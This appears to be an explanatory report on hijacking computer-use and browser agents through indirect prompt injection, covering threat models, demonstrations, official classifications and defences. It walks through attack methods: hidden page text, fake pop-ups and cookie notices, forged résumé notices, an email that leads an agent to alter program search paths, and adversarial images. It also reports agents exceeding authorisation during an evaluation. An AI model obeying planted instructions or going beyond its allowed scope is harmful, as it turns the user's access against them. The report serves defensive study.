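# Hijacking of computer-use agents: threat models and documented demonstrations

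## What is a computer-use agent, and what counts as hijacking one?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that reads a screen and acts through a mouse, keyboard and often a command line. If a user asks for an expense report, for example, the agent opens the necessary programs and fills in the entries. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works inside a web browser, often one where the user is already logged in to email, a bank or an employer's systems. An agent is hijacked when an outsider causes it to pursue the outsider's goal with the user's access. The outsider often doesn't need a password or a flaw in the operating system, because the agent reads text that strangers can write and may act on it.

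### The working loop

The part of the agent that chooses what to do is a large language model, which takes in text and images and produces text. It has no direct connection to the machine. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its screenshots and tools and carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes the exchange using a small errand, saving a picture of a cat to the desktop:

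1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions. Anthropic's current list has 17, among them taking a screenshot, zooming in on a region, clicking, dragging, scrolling and typing.
2. The model replies with an action. If it asks for a screenshot, the harness takes one and sends it back as an image.
3. The model works out from the image where the browser icon lies and replies with a click at a pair of pixel coordinates. The harness turns this into a real click.
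4. The harness returns the outcome, normally with a fresh screenshot, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model replies with ordinary text instead of an action, or when the harness reaches its limit on rounds.

The user does not have to do anything while this runs. The model can return several actions at once (click here, type this, take a screenshot), which the harness runs in order, so a multistep action may finish before anyone sees a new screen. Anthropic therefore advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to place the check before each action, because a check once per turn would come too late.

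The harness adds every result to the conversation that holds the user's request. Once an advertisement, a file name or a stranger's email has appeared in a screenshot, it is part of the input the model uses to choose its next action.

### Command lines, files and accounts

An agent that can only click around an empty virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one) can do its user little harm. Anthropic recommends a similar setup, a sandboxed environment kept away from sensitive data. But Claude typically has a command-line tool and a text editor as well as the screen controls, and many useful tasks require even more access.

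An agent with command-line access can run a program or alter thousands of files with one line of text. No window has to open, so a user watching the screen may see nothing. An agent with access to files can read private documents, and it may also encounter text written by an outsider. Access to logged-in accounts probably increases the potential harm most, because websites generally treat clicks from the user's session as the user's own. OpenAI's agent Dots can sign in to websites with passwords from managers such as 1Password, and some American subscribers can let it make purchases, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. Anthropic warns developers that letting an agent work inside applications that require a login increases the risk of bad outcomes from hostile text.

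In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C suggests roughly estimating the possible damage as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

### From a developers' beta to consumer software

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic opened a public beta of computer use, which let developers direct Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look at a screen, move a cursor, click and type. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) describes the beta as the first of its kind from a frontier model. Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone", said the model had trouble scrolling and dragging, and suggested starting with low-risk tasks. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the model scored 14.9% using only screenshots and 22.0% when allowed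 more steps. The next-best system scored 7.8%. Anthropic also asked developers, in its documentation from the beta period, to inform end users of the risks and obtain their consent.

Browser products came next, with mixed results. The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop* reports that OpenAI's Operator was not reliable enough to gain real traction. It also describes a bigger step in March 2026, when Anthropic let Claude control a user's own Mac as a research preview. Claude would take over the desktop only when it had no direct connection to the application it needed.

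By autumn 2026 most large AI companies offered something similar. OpenAI made computer use a headline feature of its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, although Forlini (2026) observed in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that it was still not a mainstream part of most people's work. On 29 September OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents with their own cloud computers, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*. On 1 October GitHub (2026) released a public preview in which its Copilot assistant operates desktop applications on macOS and Windows. Copilot asks for approval before it controls an application, and the user can choose to always allow that application.

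Google added computer use to its Gemini app for Mac on 19 November. Deutscher (2026), in *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app*, describes an assistant that works in a background window while the user does something else, provides an optional preview pane, and requests approval before key actions. Meta's Muse agent can also work with local applications and data on a Mac. Several of these products therefore now run where people keep their own files and accounts, and the user may well not be watching.

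Computer-use agents have improved enough that researchers replaced the original OSWorld test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) notes that the first version's tasks were mostly short and narrow, and it replaces them with long professional workflows that cross several applications. The new test has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra a score of 72.6%, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra needed about 40 minutes for each task, while Sol took about 75. OpenAI ran these tests itself, used only the tasks that need no internet access, and estimated the times by simulation. The score includes partial credit, so it does not mean that Astra finishes 73% of the tasks, and it is not comparable with the 14.9% from 2024. Still, an agent that works for 40 minutes across several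 applications can read a lot of content that its user did not write.

### Indirect prompt injection

Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone other than the user or a trusted operator can write, such as a web page, an incoming email, a shared document, or a product review. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in such content to redirect the AI system that reads it.

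The phrase "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and researchers at first assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker could steer a chatbot that somebody else was using by putting instructions into material the model was likely to retrieve. One target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. Invisible text on that page was enough to affect the model.

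Greshake and colleagues compared letting such a system process untrusted text to running untrusted code. Chatbots in early 2023 had fewer ways to act than today's agents, and many of the harms in the paper come from what the chatbot tells its user, such as slanted summaries and links to scam sites. But Greshake and colleagues also anticipated intrusions through future automated systems that would run with little oversight.

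Injection is a method of hijacking, and it can fail. An agent that reads the planted instruction but carries on with the user's task has not been hijacked.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Ordinary software has a similar-looking problem called SQL injection. A visitor types database commands into a web form, a badly written program passes them on, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

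David C argues that this repair has no equivalent for a language model. The model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him, and that line reaches the model in the same prompt as the recruiter's instruction. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that a less privileged party can get to misuse its privileges. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix this flaw the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

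Developers label the text a model reads to show whether it comes from the user, the model or a tool such as a browser, and the model should treat tool output as information that carries no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal activity reflects those labels. They put different labels on identical neutral passages and trained a simple classifier to recognise each passage's label from that activity alone. They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% for reasoning. When the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as user input, the way the text sounded outweighed the label, and the same passages still scored 85% for reasoning and 2% for user input.

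The gardening case involved one small model, gpt-oss-20b, though the paper reports similar results in others. The effect also correlated with the success of actual attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest, though other factors may contribute.

In one of the paper's own tests, however, standard injections hidden in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist these injections because they have memorised familiar attacks, which would leave them exposed to unfamiliar ones. Anthropic trains Claude to resist injections and scans screenshots for them, but still tells developers that Claude sometimes follows commands in content "even when they conflict with your instructions".

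### Three ways an agent can do harm

When an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, the log may look the same whether an outsider planted the instruction, the user asked for it, or the agent made a mistake. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies harms from tool use by root cause rather than surface behaviour. This report uses the same rule to decide what counts as hijacking.

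Anthropic's account of the defences for Claude's browser extension gives a hypothetical example of a hijack by an outsider. A user asks the agent to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor inquiry but contains instructions that the user cannot see. The agent follows them and forwards confidential messages to an outside address before drafting the replies. The user asked for nothing harmful and may not notice that the messages were forwarded.

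An agent that runs a phishing campaign on its user's orders has not been hijacked, because it is pursuing that user's own goal. The AgentHarm benchmark tests how often agents comply with such requests. According to Li and colleagues' summary, GPT-4o completed 48 to 55% of the benchmark's harmful tasks without any attempt to bypass the model's refusals. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

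An agent can also exceed its authorisation with no attacker involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI has since built a test informed by the incident. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

Good behaviour in one of these cases is poor evidence of good behaviour in the others. A model that refuses every criminal request from its user may still obey an instruction hidden in an email, because the task it accepted was innocent. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four benchmarks that covered harmful requests, indirect injection and goals pursued in ways that break implicit constraints. They found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that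 runs from 0 to 1, was 0.10. Four benchmarks are too few to prove that the three kinds of safety are independent, but the result is reason enough not to infer resistance to hijacking from a general safety score.

Greshake and colleagues describe attackers who trick users into pasting hostile text into a chatbot. This case is borderline, but an agent that acts on the text has still been hijacked, because it is pursuing the goal of an outsider. The outsider may be anyone who can get text in front of the agent.

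## Who is the attacker, and what do security researchers assume about them?

Because attackers differ in what they can do, security researchers begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what the researchers assume is safe. An attacker who can practice for a week on a copy of the agent is much stronger than one who leaves a single comment on a public forum and never learns what happened. Two studies of the same agent can therefore report very different success rates because their threat models differ.

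### The parts of a threat model

Researchers who study hijacking usually assume that the attacker can change very little, perhaps one email, product review or forum comment. They normally assume the attacker cannot edit the user's request or tamper with the machine, because anyone who could do that would have little need to trick the agent.

An attacker may or may not know the model, the harness, the user's task and the available tools, and has to guess at the rest, such as whether the agent can send email. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured how much it helps to know the model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of test scenarios, while the strongest attack that CAISI and British government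 testers wrote specifically for that model succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings that the testers had not used while writing them, so an attacker who knows the model may not need to know much about the victim's setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but the gap is a good reason to distrust any test that uses only old attacks.

The attacker may also get more than one try. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. An attack that works 5% of the time then has about a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, though. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts at 57% would have raised it to almost 100%, so the agent presumably resisted some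 of the attacks every time.

Repeating an attack exploits only the randomness in a model's output. An adaptive attacker also revises the attack based on how the agent responded, which requires feedback that an attacker who posts a forum comment may not get.

Researchers also assume that the attacker can't compromise certain parts of the setup, typically the user, the operating system and the harness. They have to assume this because no defence works against an attacker who controls everything. But a real attacker has no reason to avoid these targets, and a defence's success in the laboratory doesn't show whether it would stop attacks that come through them.

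### What the attacker wants

Security engineers commonly sort harms by the property the attacker violates. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read information. Integrity means that nobody alters data or systems without authorization, and availability means that authorized users can reach data and systems when they need to.

In one of CAISI's test scenarios, the agent breaches confidentiality by sending all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. In another, it compromises integrity by downloading and running a program from an untrusted address. This may be the most serious of the simple cases, since the attacker can then run any code on the user's computer and begin a conventional intrusion. In a third, the agent attacks availability by deleting the user's only copy of a file. In a scenario that combines several of these attacks, the agent emails the contents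 of the user's five largest files to an outsider, deletes the originals, and sends the user a ransom demand.

Some harms are harder to classify. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is checking a user's inbox for urgent messages. An injection makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Nothing leaks and the email is still there, but the user misses the deadline. I would count this as a loss of integrity, although for the user it feels much like a loss of availability. In another CAISI scenario, the agent sends everyone the user is due to meet a personalised email with a link the attacker could control, so the main victims are the user's colleagues.

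An average success rate across such different goals can mislead, because it counts a harmless email to a stranger the same as a mass theft of files. CAISI therefore suggests looking at the success rate for each malicious task separately.

### Three published threat models

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition on the Gray Swan Arena platform, where participants attacked agents for a share of $40,000 in prizes. In 8 of the 41 scenarios the agent operated a screen, and in the rest it wrote code or called software tools directly. For each scenario, the organisers prepared a conversation between a user and an agent, with a gap in one source (an email, a file or a web page) for the participant's text. Participants read the whole conversation before writing, knew exactly which action would count as a success, and could see which tools the agent had used so far. The agent then had a single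 turn, in which it could take several actions. In most scenarios the attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply, because the organisers assumed that users rarely read anything else.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, describe an automated attacker that learns from its failures. It controls one bounded region of untrusted content, such as a forum post, and plants its text before the agent starts. It cannot change the user's instruction, the operating system or anything outside that region, and it does not intervene once the agent begins to act. After each run, however, it receives the screens the agent saw, the actions it took, whatever reasoning the model returned to the application, and the verdict on whether the attack worked. It has no access to the model's weights, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or its hidden reasoning. The attacker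 looks for the injection $z^*$ that solves

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z \in Z}\; \Pr\left[\text{harm}(s)=1 \ \text{and}\ \text{task}(s)=1\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the web pages and the machine after the run, and $Z$ is the set of injections that the threat model permits. The formula uses a probability because the same agent may behave differently on two identical runs. The "and" means that an attack counts only if the agent does the harm and also finishes what the user asked for.

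In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) present SA-CUA, an agent designed to resist hijacking by hiding untrusted parts of the screen from the model that chooses the actions. They assume that the user has made a one-time list of trusted websites and email contacts, and that the attacker can write only user-generated content. They define this broadly, as anything that a party other than the site's operator can cause to display differently. The time on a forum post therefore counts, because the poster chose when to post, but the word "created" beside it does not. An advertisement from an outside company would also count. They treat files from the internet as untrusted too.

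| | Dziemian and colleagues (Gray Swan competition) | Xiong and colleagues (SIR) | Seip and colleagues (SA-CUA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can write | A fixed part of one source | One bounded region, such as a forum post | Third-party content such as posts, emails, listings and reviews |
| What the attacker knows | The conversation so far, the target action, and the tools already used | The location of the injection, and the screens, actions and outcomes of earlier runs | The threat model sets no limit |
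| Retries | Participants can try repeatedly before submitting an attack | Up to 10 attempts per case | The threat model sets no limit |
| What counts as success | The harmful action, usually with nothing suspicious in the final reply | The harmful action and the user's task, both in the same run | The agent pursues the attacker's goal |
| What the researchers take to be safe | Everything outside the one source | The user's instruction, the operating system and all other content | The user, and the listed sites and contacts |

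The last column lists no limits, which makes sense for a defence. Seip and colleagues want a guarantee, and one that failed as soon as the attacker learned how the agent works would be of little use.

### One task under three sets of assumptions

In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read a software project's forum thread and install the project. An outsider has posted a comment in the thread that presents a harmful step as part of the normal setup. The agent may follow it and delete a sensitive file, loosen a permission or upload a password, without the user ever seeing the instruction.

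In the Gray Swan competition, the conversation would already contain the user's request and the open thread, with a gap for the comment. The participant could word the comment to fit that request, whereas an attacker outside the competition would first have to find out what a stranger had asked an agent to do. The agent would then have to report an ordinary installation. The participant could not add a second comment that builds on the agent's response to the first.

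Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because real attackers would know less than the competition's participants. This seems right about information, but the competition also makes the attacker's job harder in some ways. If the attacker's comment gets the agent to upload a password and the agent mentions this in its reply, the attack usually counts as a failure, even though the attacker has the password. The overall rate also averages over participants of very different skill. An expert who doesn't mind being discovered might well succeed more often than the published figures suggest.

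SIR's attacker can post the comment, watch what the agent does with it, and rewrite it up to nine times. People who post on forums cannot watch a stranger's screen, but Xiong and colleagues argue that an attacker can practise on an agent they have access to and use what they learn on others. In their tests, lessons from attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 also improved attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash without further feedback. Assuming that the attacker can watch the agent is therefore more realistic than it looks, at least where the attacker can get access to a similar one.

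Requiring the installation to succeed as well excludes attackers who want to destroy files and may not care whether the software works afterwards. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only compromises that preserve the user's task. Their model also leaves out forum moderators, who might remove the comment between attempts.

For SA-CUA, the comment is untrusted even if the user has listed both the forum and the site that hosts the code, because any member of the forum could have written it. Seip and colleagues pay particular attention to an attack that needs no visible instruction, in which the comment gives the name of the attacker's software instead of the real one. The agent expects a name, so nothing about the form of the false one is suspicious.

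The threat model excludes cyberattacks on the trusted sources themselves, such as a break-in at the hosting site or the takeover of a listed contact's email account. It also depends on the user's judgment about what to list. The exclusion seems reasonable to me, but attackers do break into trusted sites and accounts, and the user of such an agent should know that the guarantee doesn't cover those attacks.

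None of the three models covers what happens after the agent's current task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts threats partly by how long they take to have an effect, from a single call to the model to many sessions. A document that the agent reads during a routine search might corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later. In the forum example, the agent might finish the installation correctly but save a false note about where to download software in future, and all three tests would record no harm. Chu found no benchmark in the survey that tests for effects across sessions. Chu classified the 116 papers alone, so the exact counts may be slightly off, but classification errors are less likely to explain finding no such benchmark at all.

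### The confused deputy

How can the commenter, who only has permission to post on a forum, delete files on someone else's computer?

In an older example, several people share a computer whose compiler (a program that turns source code into software) keeps billing records in a file that ordinary users cannot change. The compiler also lets each user choose the output file. A user who names the billing file can get the compiler to overwrite it, because the compiler has permission to change that file and the operating system doesn't check the user's permission. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

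A hijacked agent fits the description well. It acts as the user's deputy, and when it acts for a stranger instead, permission checks still pass because the request comes from the user's session.

The programmer can repair the compiler by having it open the output file with the requesting user's permissions instead of its own. This works because the compiler can tell who made each request. An agent can't tell this as reliably, which is why David C describes language models as inherently confusable. When the model replies with a click, nothing in the click shows whether the user's request or the stranger's comment led to it.

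Chu attributes every surveyed attack on agents' tool-use layer to one cause, "principal trust inversion". In security, a principal is a party on whose authority a system acts. Chu's idea resembles the confused deputy problem. If Chu is right, a defence that recognises particular hostile phrases treats a symptom. A more general defence would limit what the agent can do on an outsider's behalf, or keep the outsider's text away from the part of the system that decides what to do.

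### Are these old attacks on missing protections?

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that an agent already does the work of an operating system but lacks an operating system's defences. The title refers to ring 0, the processor's most privileged mode, in which the core of the operating system runs. Ordinary programs run in a restricted mode, ring 3, which limits the damage a hostile program can do. According to Li and colleagues, an agent has no such internal division, so whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether it follows the user's request or a stranger's text.

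One paper compares agents against 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a proper equivalent in agents. Another 65 were missing, most of them protections such as privilege separation, resource limits, and tamper-proof records. The remaining 40 had a weakened or altered counterpart, or were new. The paper attributes these differences to history. Operating systems acquired each protection in response to a particular threat, over five decades, and their designers assumed that a running program might be hostile. Agents gained the corresponding functions in about three years, and their developers treated the model as a cooperative component.

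On this view, several attacks on agents are familiar ones under new names. Indirect prompt injection is control-flow hijacking, in which untrusted input takes control of what a program does next. Poisoning an agent's memory amounts to tampering with a data store that has no integrity protection. The established remedy is a reference monitor, a component that checks every access, that a program cannot bypass or tamper with, and that is simple enough to verify. Li and colleagues point out that a rule in the prompt, such as "never delete files", meets none of these conditions because it works only if the model obeys it.

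They also ran thirteen experiments on three commercial coding agents, covering 25 mechanisms whose enforcement they could not determine from the documentation. The results matched their analysis for 16 mechanisms, refined it for 7 and changed the verdict for 2. In one case, a restriction on one of an agent's tools did not apply to another that could do the same thing. The experiments test whether a boundary holds, not how often an attacker would get through it. The count of 65 missing mechanisms does not measure risk either, because the textbook list weights every mechanism equally.

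Li and colleagues left browser and computer-use agents out of their comparison of products, so applying the analogy to an agent that operates a screen is an inference. Much of that inference seems safe, because a computer-use agent with a command line has the same broad authority as a coding agent, and confining it would limit the damage in the same way.

Clicks are harder to monitor than an ordinary program's requests to the operating system. A request to delete a file specifies both the operation and the file, so a monitor can check them. A click specifies only a position on the screen, and Seip and colleagues observe that its effect depends on what lies under the cursor, which might be a harmless menu or a button that the attacker controls. A monitor for a computer-use agent would first have to work out what the click means, possibly from incomplete information.

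Some harm also requires only the permissions an agent should have. An agent that sorts email must be able to mark messages as read, so no system of privileges would stop a hijacked agent from marking the wrong one. This gap is more than theoretical, since Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions that were related to the agent's task.

My main doubt concerns the model, which Li and colleagues treat as the agent's processor. They leave its properties out of their comparison, but a conventional processor can refuse to execute memory that the operating system has marked as data, and a language model has no equivalent refusal. The comparison therefore explains very well why a hijack does so much damage, but it explains less well why the hijack happens.

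They accept that some problems have no counterpart in operating systems, and identify five:

- The agent writes its own audit log.
- An agent that resumes an earlier session trusts what it loads.
- The agent has no clock it can trust.
- Errors arrive as text.
- Tokens are a computing resource and also cost money.

An ordinary program can respond to an error code in a fixed way, but a model has to read the error message, which an attacker may have written.

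### How official bodies classify hijacking

CAISI defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection that causes an agent to do unintended, harmful things. The definition fits the cases covered here, but this report uses "hijacking" to mean the result of a successful injection, not a type of injection.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) places hijacking in a wider group. It distinguishes the risks that come with using a machine-learning model from ordinary software flaws, such as a bug in a login system, and divides them into three classes:

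1. An attacker supplies hostile data, either while developers train the model or while it is in use. Indirect prompt injection belongs here.
2. Somebody has deliberately built a backdoor into the model.
3. An uncompromised model threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability through its own behaviour, for instance by pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend.

NIST used this document to gather evidence, so the classes are a working division rather than a standard. Like the previous section, they separate an outsider's attack from an agent's own misconduct.

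OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, puts "Agent Goal Hijack" (ASI01) first among the risks to agentic applications. Lumenova AI (2026), a company that sells AI governance software, describes the category as covering language or related content that manipulates an agent's objectives, its choice of tasks or its decisions. This description does not require the attacker to be an outsider. Lumenova AI illustrates the OWASP risks with its own jailbreaking experiments, in which the user tries to get a model to break its rules. A count of "goal hijacks" based on this description could therefore include cases where the user was the attacker, and it would not be comparable with a count based on CAISI's definition.

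MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Version 2026.07 divides an attack into 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different stages, and lists techniques for achieving them. Each technique has a maturity label (Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized) that distinguishes possibilities on paper from techniques with a stronger record. In the forum example, getting the agent to run a hostile program would probably come under Execution, and sending the user's files away under Exfiltration. CAISI's and OWASP's terms don't distinguish these stages.

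Fourteen of the 16 tactics in ATLAS link to a counterpart in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computers. The two exceptions are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack against it. The overlap gives some support to the argument in *Ring-0 by Default*, although part of the overlap exists because MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK.

Agents are a recent addition to the ATLAS catalogue. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on the first 14 techniques and subtechniques that concern them. In its section on moving from one system to another, ATLAS now also describes agents as attractive targets because they often have more permissions than a standard user account. Practical exercises are less developed than the catalogue. MITRE (2026) has begun to write scripts that defenders can use to imitate attacks on AI systems. The initial scenarios included prompt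 injection against an organisation's chatbot, which is a simpler target than an agent that can use a mouse and a command line.

### When the attacker brings the agent

All the attackers described so far need a victim who already uses an agent. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust have explored how an attacker who has already compromised a computer could install their own agent to operate it. Normally an attacker controls compromised machines by sending orders from a command-and-control server, and someone has to decide on each order. A computer-use agent could do much of this work by reading the screen and choosing the clicks and keystrokes needed to reach a goal the attacker sets. BeyondTrust's customer newsletter, *Monthly Buzz* (2026), summarised the research in April under the title "Claude & Control". BeyondTrust presents the technique as something attackers could do, and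 its summaries report no criminal use.

This report treats this case as misuse of an agent, like the phishing campaign in the previous section, rather than as hijacking. The agent has worked for the attacker from the start. There is no confused deputy, because the computer's owner never entrusted anything to the agent and no planted text redirected it. The case almost fits the literal definition of hijacking, since an outsider causes an agent to pursue the outsider's goal with the owner's access. NIST makes a similar distinction in its request for information, where it does not seek comments on the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

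Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages does not help when the harmful instructions come from the agent's own operator. It might even help the attacker by making the agent harder for anyone else to divert. Protection depends instead on the model refusing criminal requests, the provider noticing abuse, and the ordinary security of the computer.

The two kinds of attack can still occur in sequence. If a forum comment gets a user's agent to download and run a hostile program, the attacker then controls the machine and could install a second agent on it. Only the first agent was hijacked, and removing the comment would not stop the second.

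## How does content on a screen become an action on the machine?

A hostile comment on a forum causes harm only if the agent encounters it, treats it as relevant to the task, adopts its instruction, turns the instruction into clicks or commands, and carries these out with the user's access. The attack can fail at any of these five stages, and different protections apply at each one.

A trace in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) shows all five. An agent working on a Linux desktop reads an email with instructions to change where the computer looks for programs. Without checking the sender or the folder named in the email, it clicks to open a terminal, types an extra line into a settings file, and presses Return to apply the change. From then on, the computer searches a folder the attacker controls before its own folders, so a hostile program placed there could run instead of a genuine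 one.

### From reading to acting

The attacker first has to guess where the agent will look. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates this by running a web agent on an ordinary task, recording which parts of each page the agent attends to, and ranking those parts as places to plant text. This requires a copy of the agent, but planting the text later requires only an ordinary account on the website. Defenses at this stage keep the text from reaching the agent. A website can remove hostile posts, a user can limit the agent to a few sites, and a harness can hide text that strangers wrote, as SA-CUA does.

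An agent can read text on a screen without acting on it, because a page contains plenty that has nothing to do with the user's request. Guohong Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a user asks a phone agent to delete several recipes from an app. The agent reads a misleading message on the screen, concludes that the app has a fault, and opens the phone's settings to clear the app's data. The agent seems to have come up with this remedy itself. If so, a filter that looks for commands might find nothing suspicious. Recording who could have written each piece of text would help more, since a report of a fault deserves little trust if another user could have put it there.

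The agent adopts the instruction when it begins to pursue the attacker's goal. Developers try to prevent this by training the model to resist and by scanning what it reads. Adopting the goal does not itself cause harm, and Syros and colleagues' system separately assesses whether the agent adopted it and whether the agent achieved it. In a desktop test from *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), an agent accepted the injected instruction but clicked in the wrong place.

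The agent's poor aim protected the user in that case, but this protection will weaken as agents get better at clicking. A harness offers more dependable protection because it can refuse a click or ask the user to approve it first. A success rate based only on the model's output, without checking what the machine did, may also overstate how often an attack works. In a phone test from the same benchmark, the agent's predicted click landed on the button of a false warning, and the benchmark gave this its top score although nobody verified that the phone had done anything.

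Zenity points out that once the harness carries out the click, the attacker benefits from whatever access the user has granted. Syros and colleagues observe that browsers' protections, such as warnings and session-based trust, rely on human judgment and attention. One of these protections, the same-origin policy, prevents code on one website from reading the user's data on another. An agent can leak that data without breaking the policy, because it can read both tabs and copy text between them as a person could. At this stage, only limits on the agent's access can help, such as a separate account with few permissions or a machine that holds nothing valuable. Like a harness that refuses a click, these limits can still work after an attacker has fooled the model.

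### Where the hostile content sits

Plain visible text in an email, a review or a forum post is the simplest channel. The attacker may not need to hide the text, because a user whose agent works in a background window probably isn't reading along.

Whether hidden text reaches an agent depends on how the agent reads the page. Some agents receive only screenshots, while others also receive the page's code or its accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen made for assistive software. The news site Forkast describes instructions that a page's styling hides from people but not from the agent. Seip and colleagues cite two other variants. An attacker can add invisible form fields, or write into the labels that screen readers speak aloud, which also appear in the accessibility tree. An agent that works from screenshots alone should be immune to text that never appears on the screen.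 If hidden text hijacks any other agent, a user who looks at the page afterwards may see nothing wrong.

The tree and the screen often differ for reasons unrelated to an attack, so a mismatch between them is not a reliable sign of hidden text. According to Seip and colleagues, visible regions may be missing from the tree, and a page's code can remove elements from it or move them to another place. SA-CUA therefore masks everything on the screen by default and shows the planning model only the regions that its rules identify as trusted. A gap in the tree then limits what the agent can do but does not let hostile text through.

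Pop-ups and false controls exploit an agent's need to click things to do its work. The false warning in *MMA-SafetyBench* imitated a message from the phone's operating system, and the agent abandoned the cleanup its user had asked for to deal with a fake emergency. A false control may not need an alarming message. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, test agents by laying harmless-looking interface elements over the screen to draw their clicks away from the right target. They chose this method partly because models have become better at resisting injected instructions.

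False controls can also mislead an agent that is otherwise well defended against injected text. The agent in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) fixes its whole plan before it sees any page, so nothing on a page can add a step. But the plan has to allow for ordinary obstacles such as cookie notices, and it can only refer to them in general terms. If an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, the agent clicks on it and may end up on a page of the attacker's choosing. The agent is still following its plan, but the attacker has chosen what one of the steps refers to. SA-CUA reduces this risk for cookie notices by trusting only those whose identifiers match known cookie-notice providers.

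Files and invitations bring hostile content to the agent even if it never visits a hostile website. In another *MMA-SafetyBench* case, a user asks for a summary of a candidate's recent role and strengths, and the résumé contains a forged notice disguised as a personnel rule. The agent writes the summary correctly but also records a false risk status for the candidate. Calendar invitations are also useful to attackers because they can arrive without the user doing anything. Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser* describes an invitation that shows a person only a meeting time, while the agent reads the entire text.

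### Images altered against a model

An attacker can also use a picture that contains no instruction. A vision-language model, the kind that reads screenshots, turns an image into numbers and calculates a probability for each possible reply. Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the probability of a particular reply. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise that probability, limiting how much each one can change so that the image still looks nearly the same to a person.

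Researchers developed this technique on image classifiers long before web agents existed. In 2025, C. H. Wu, Shah and colleagues published VWA-Adv, an early application to agents. They altered one image on a page so that the model's intermediate text about it, such as a caption, changed in the attacker's favour. They assumed the rest of the page would stay the same, which real shopping pages rarely do. When later researchers re-tested the method and counted only actions the browser carried out, it succeeded at 9 to 16% of the attacked steps. The rate fell to 5.5% or less once the page layout or the neighbouring items changed.

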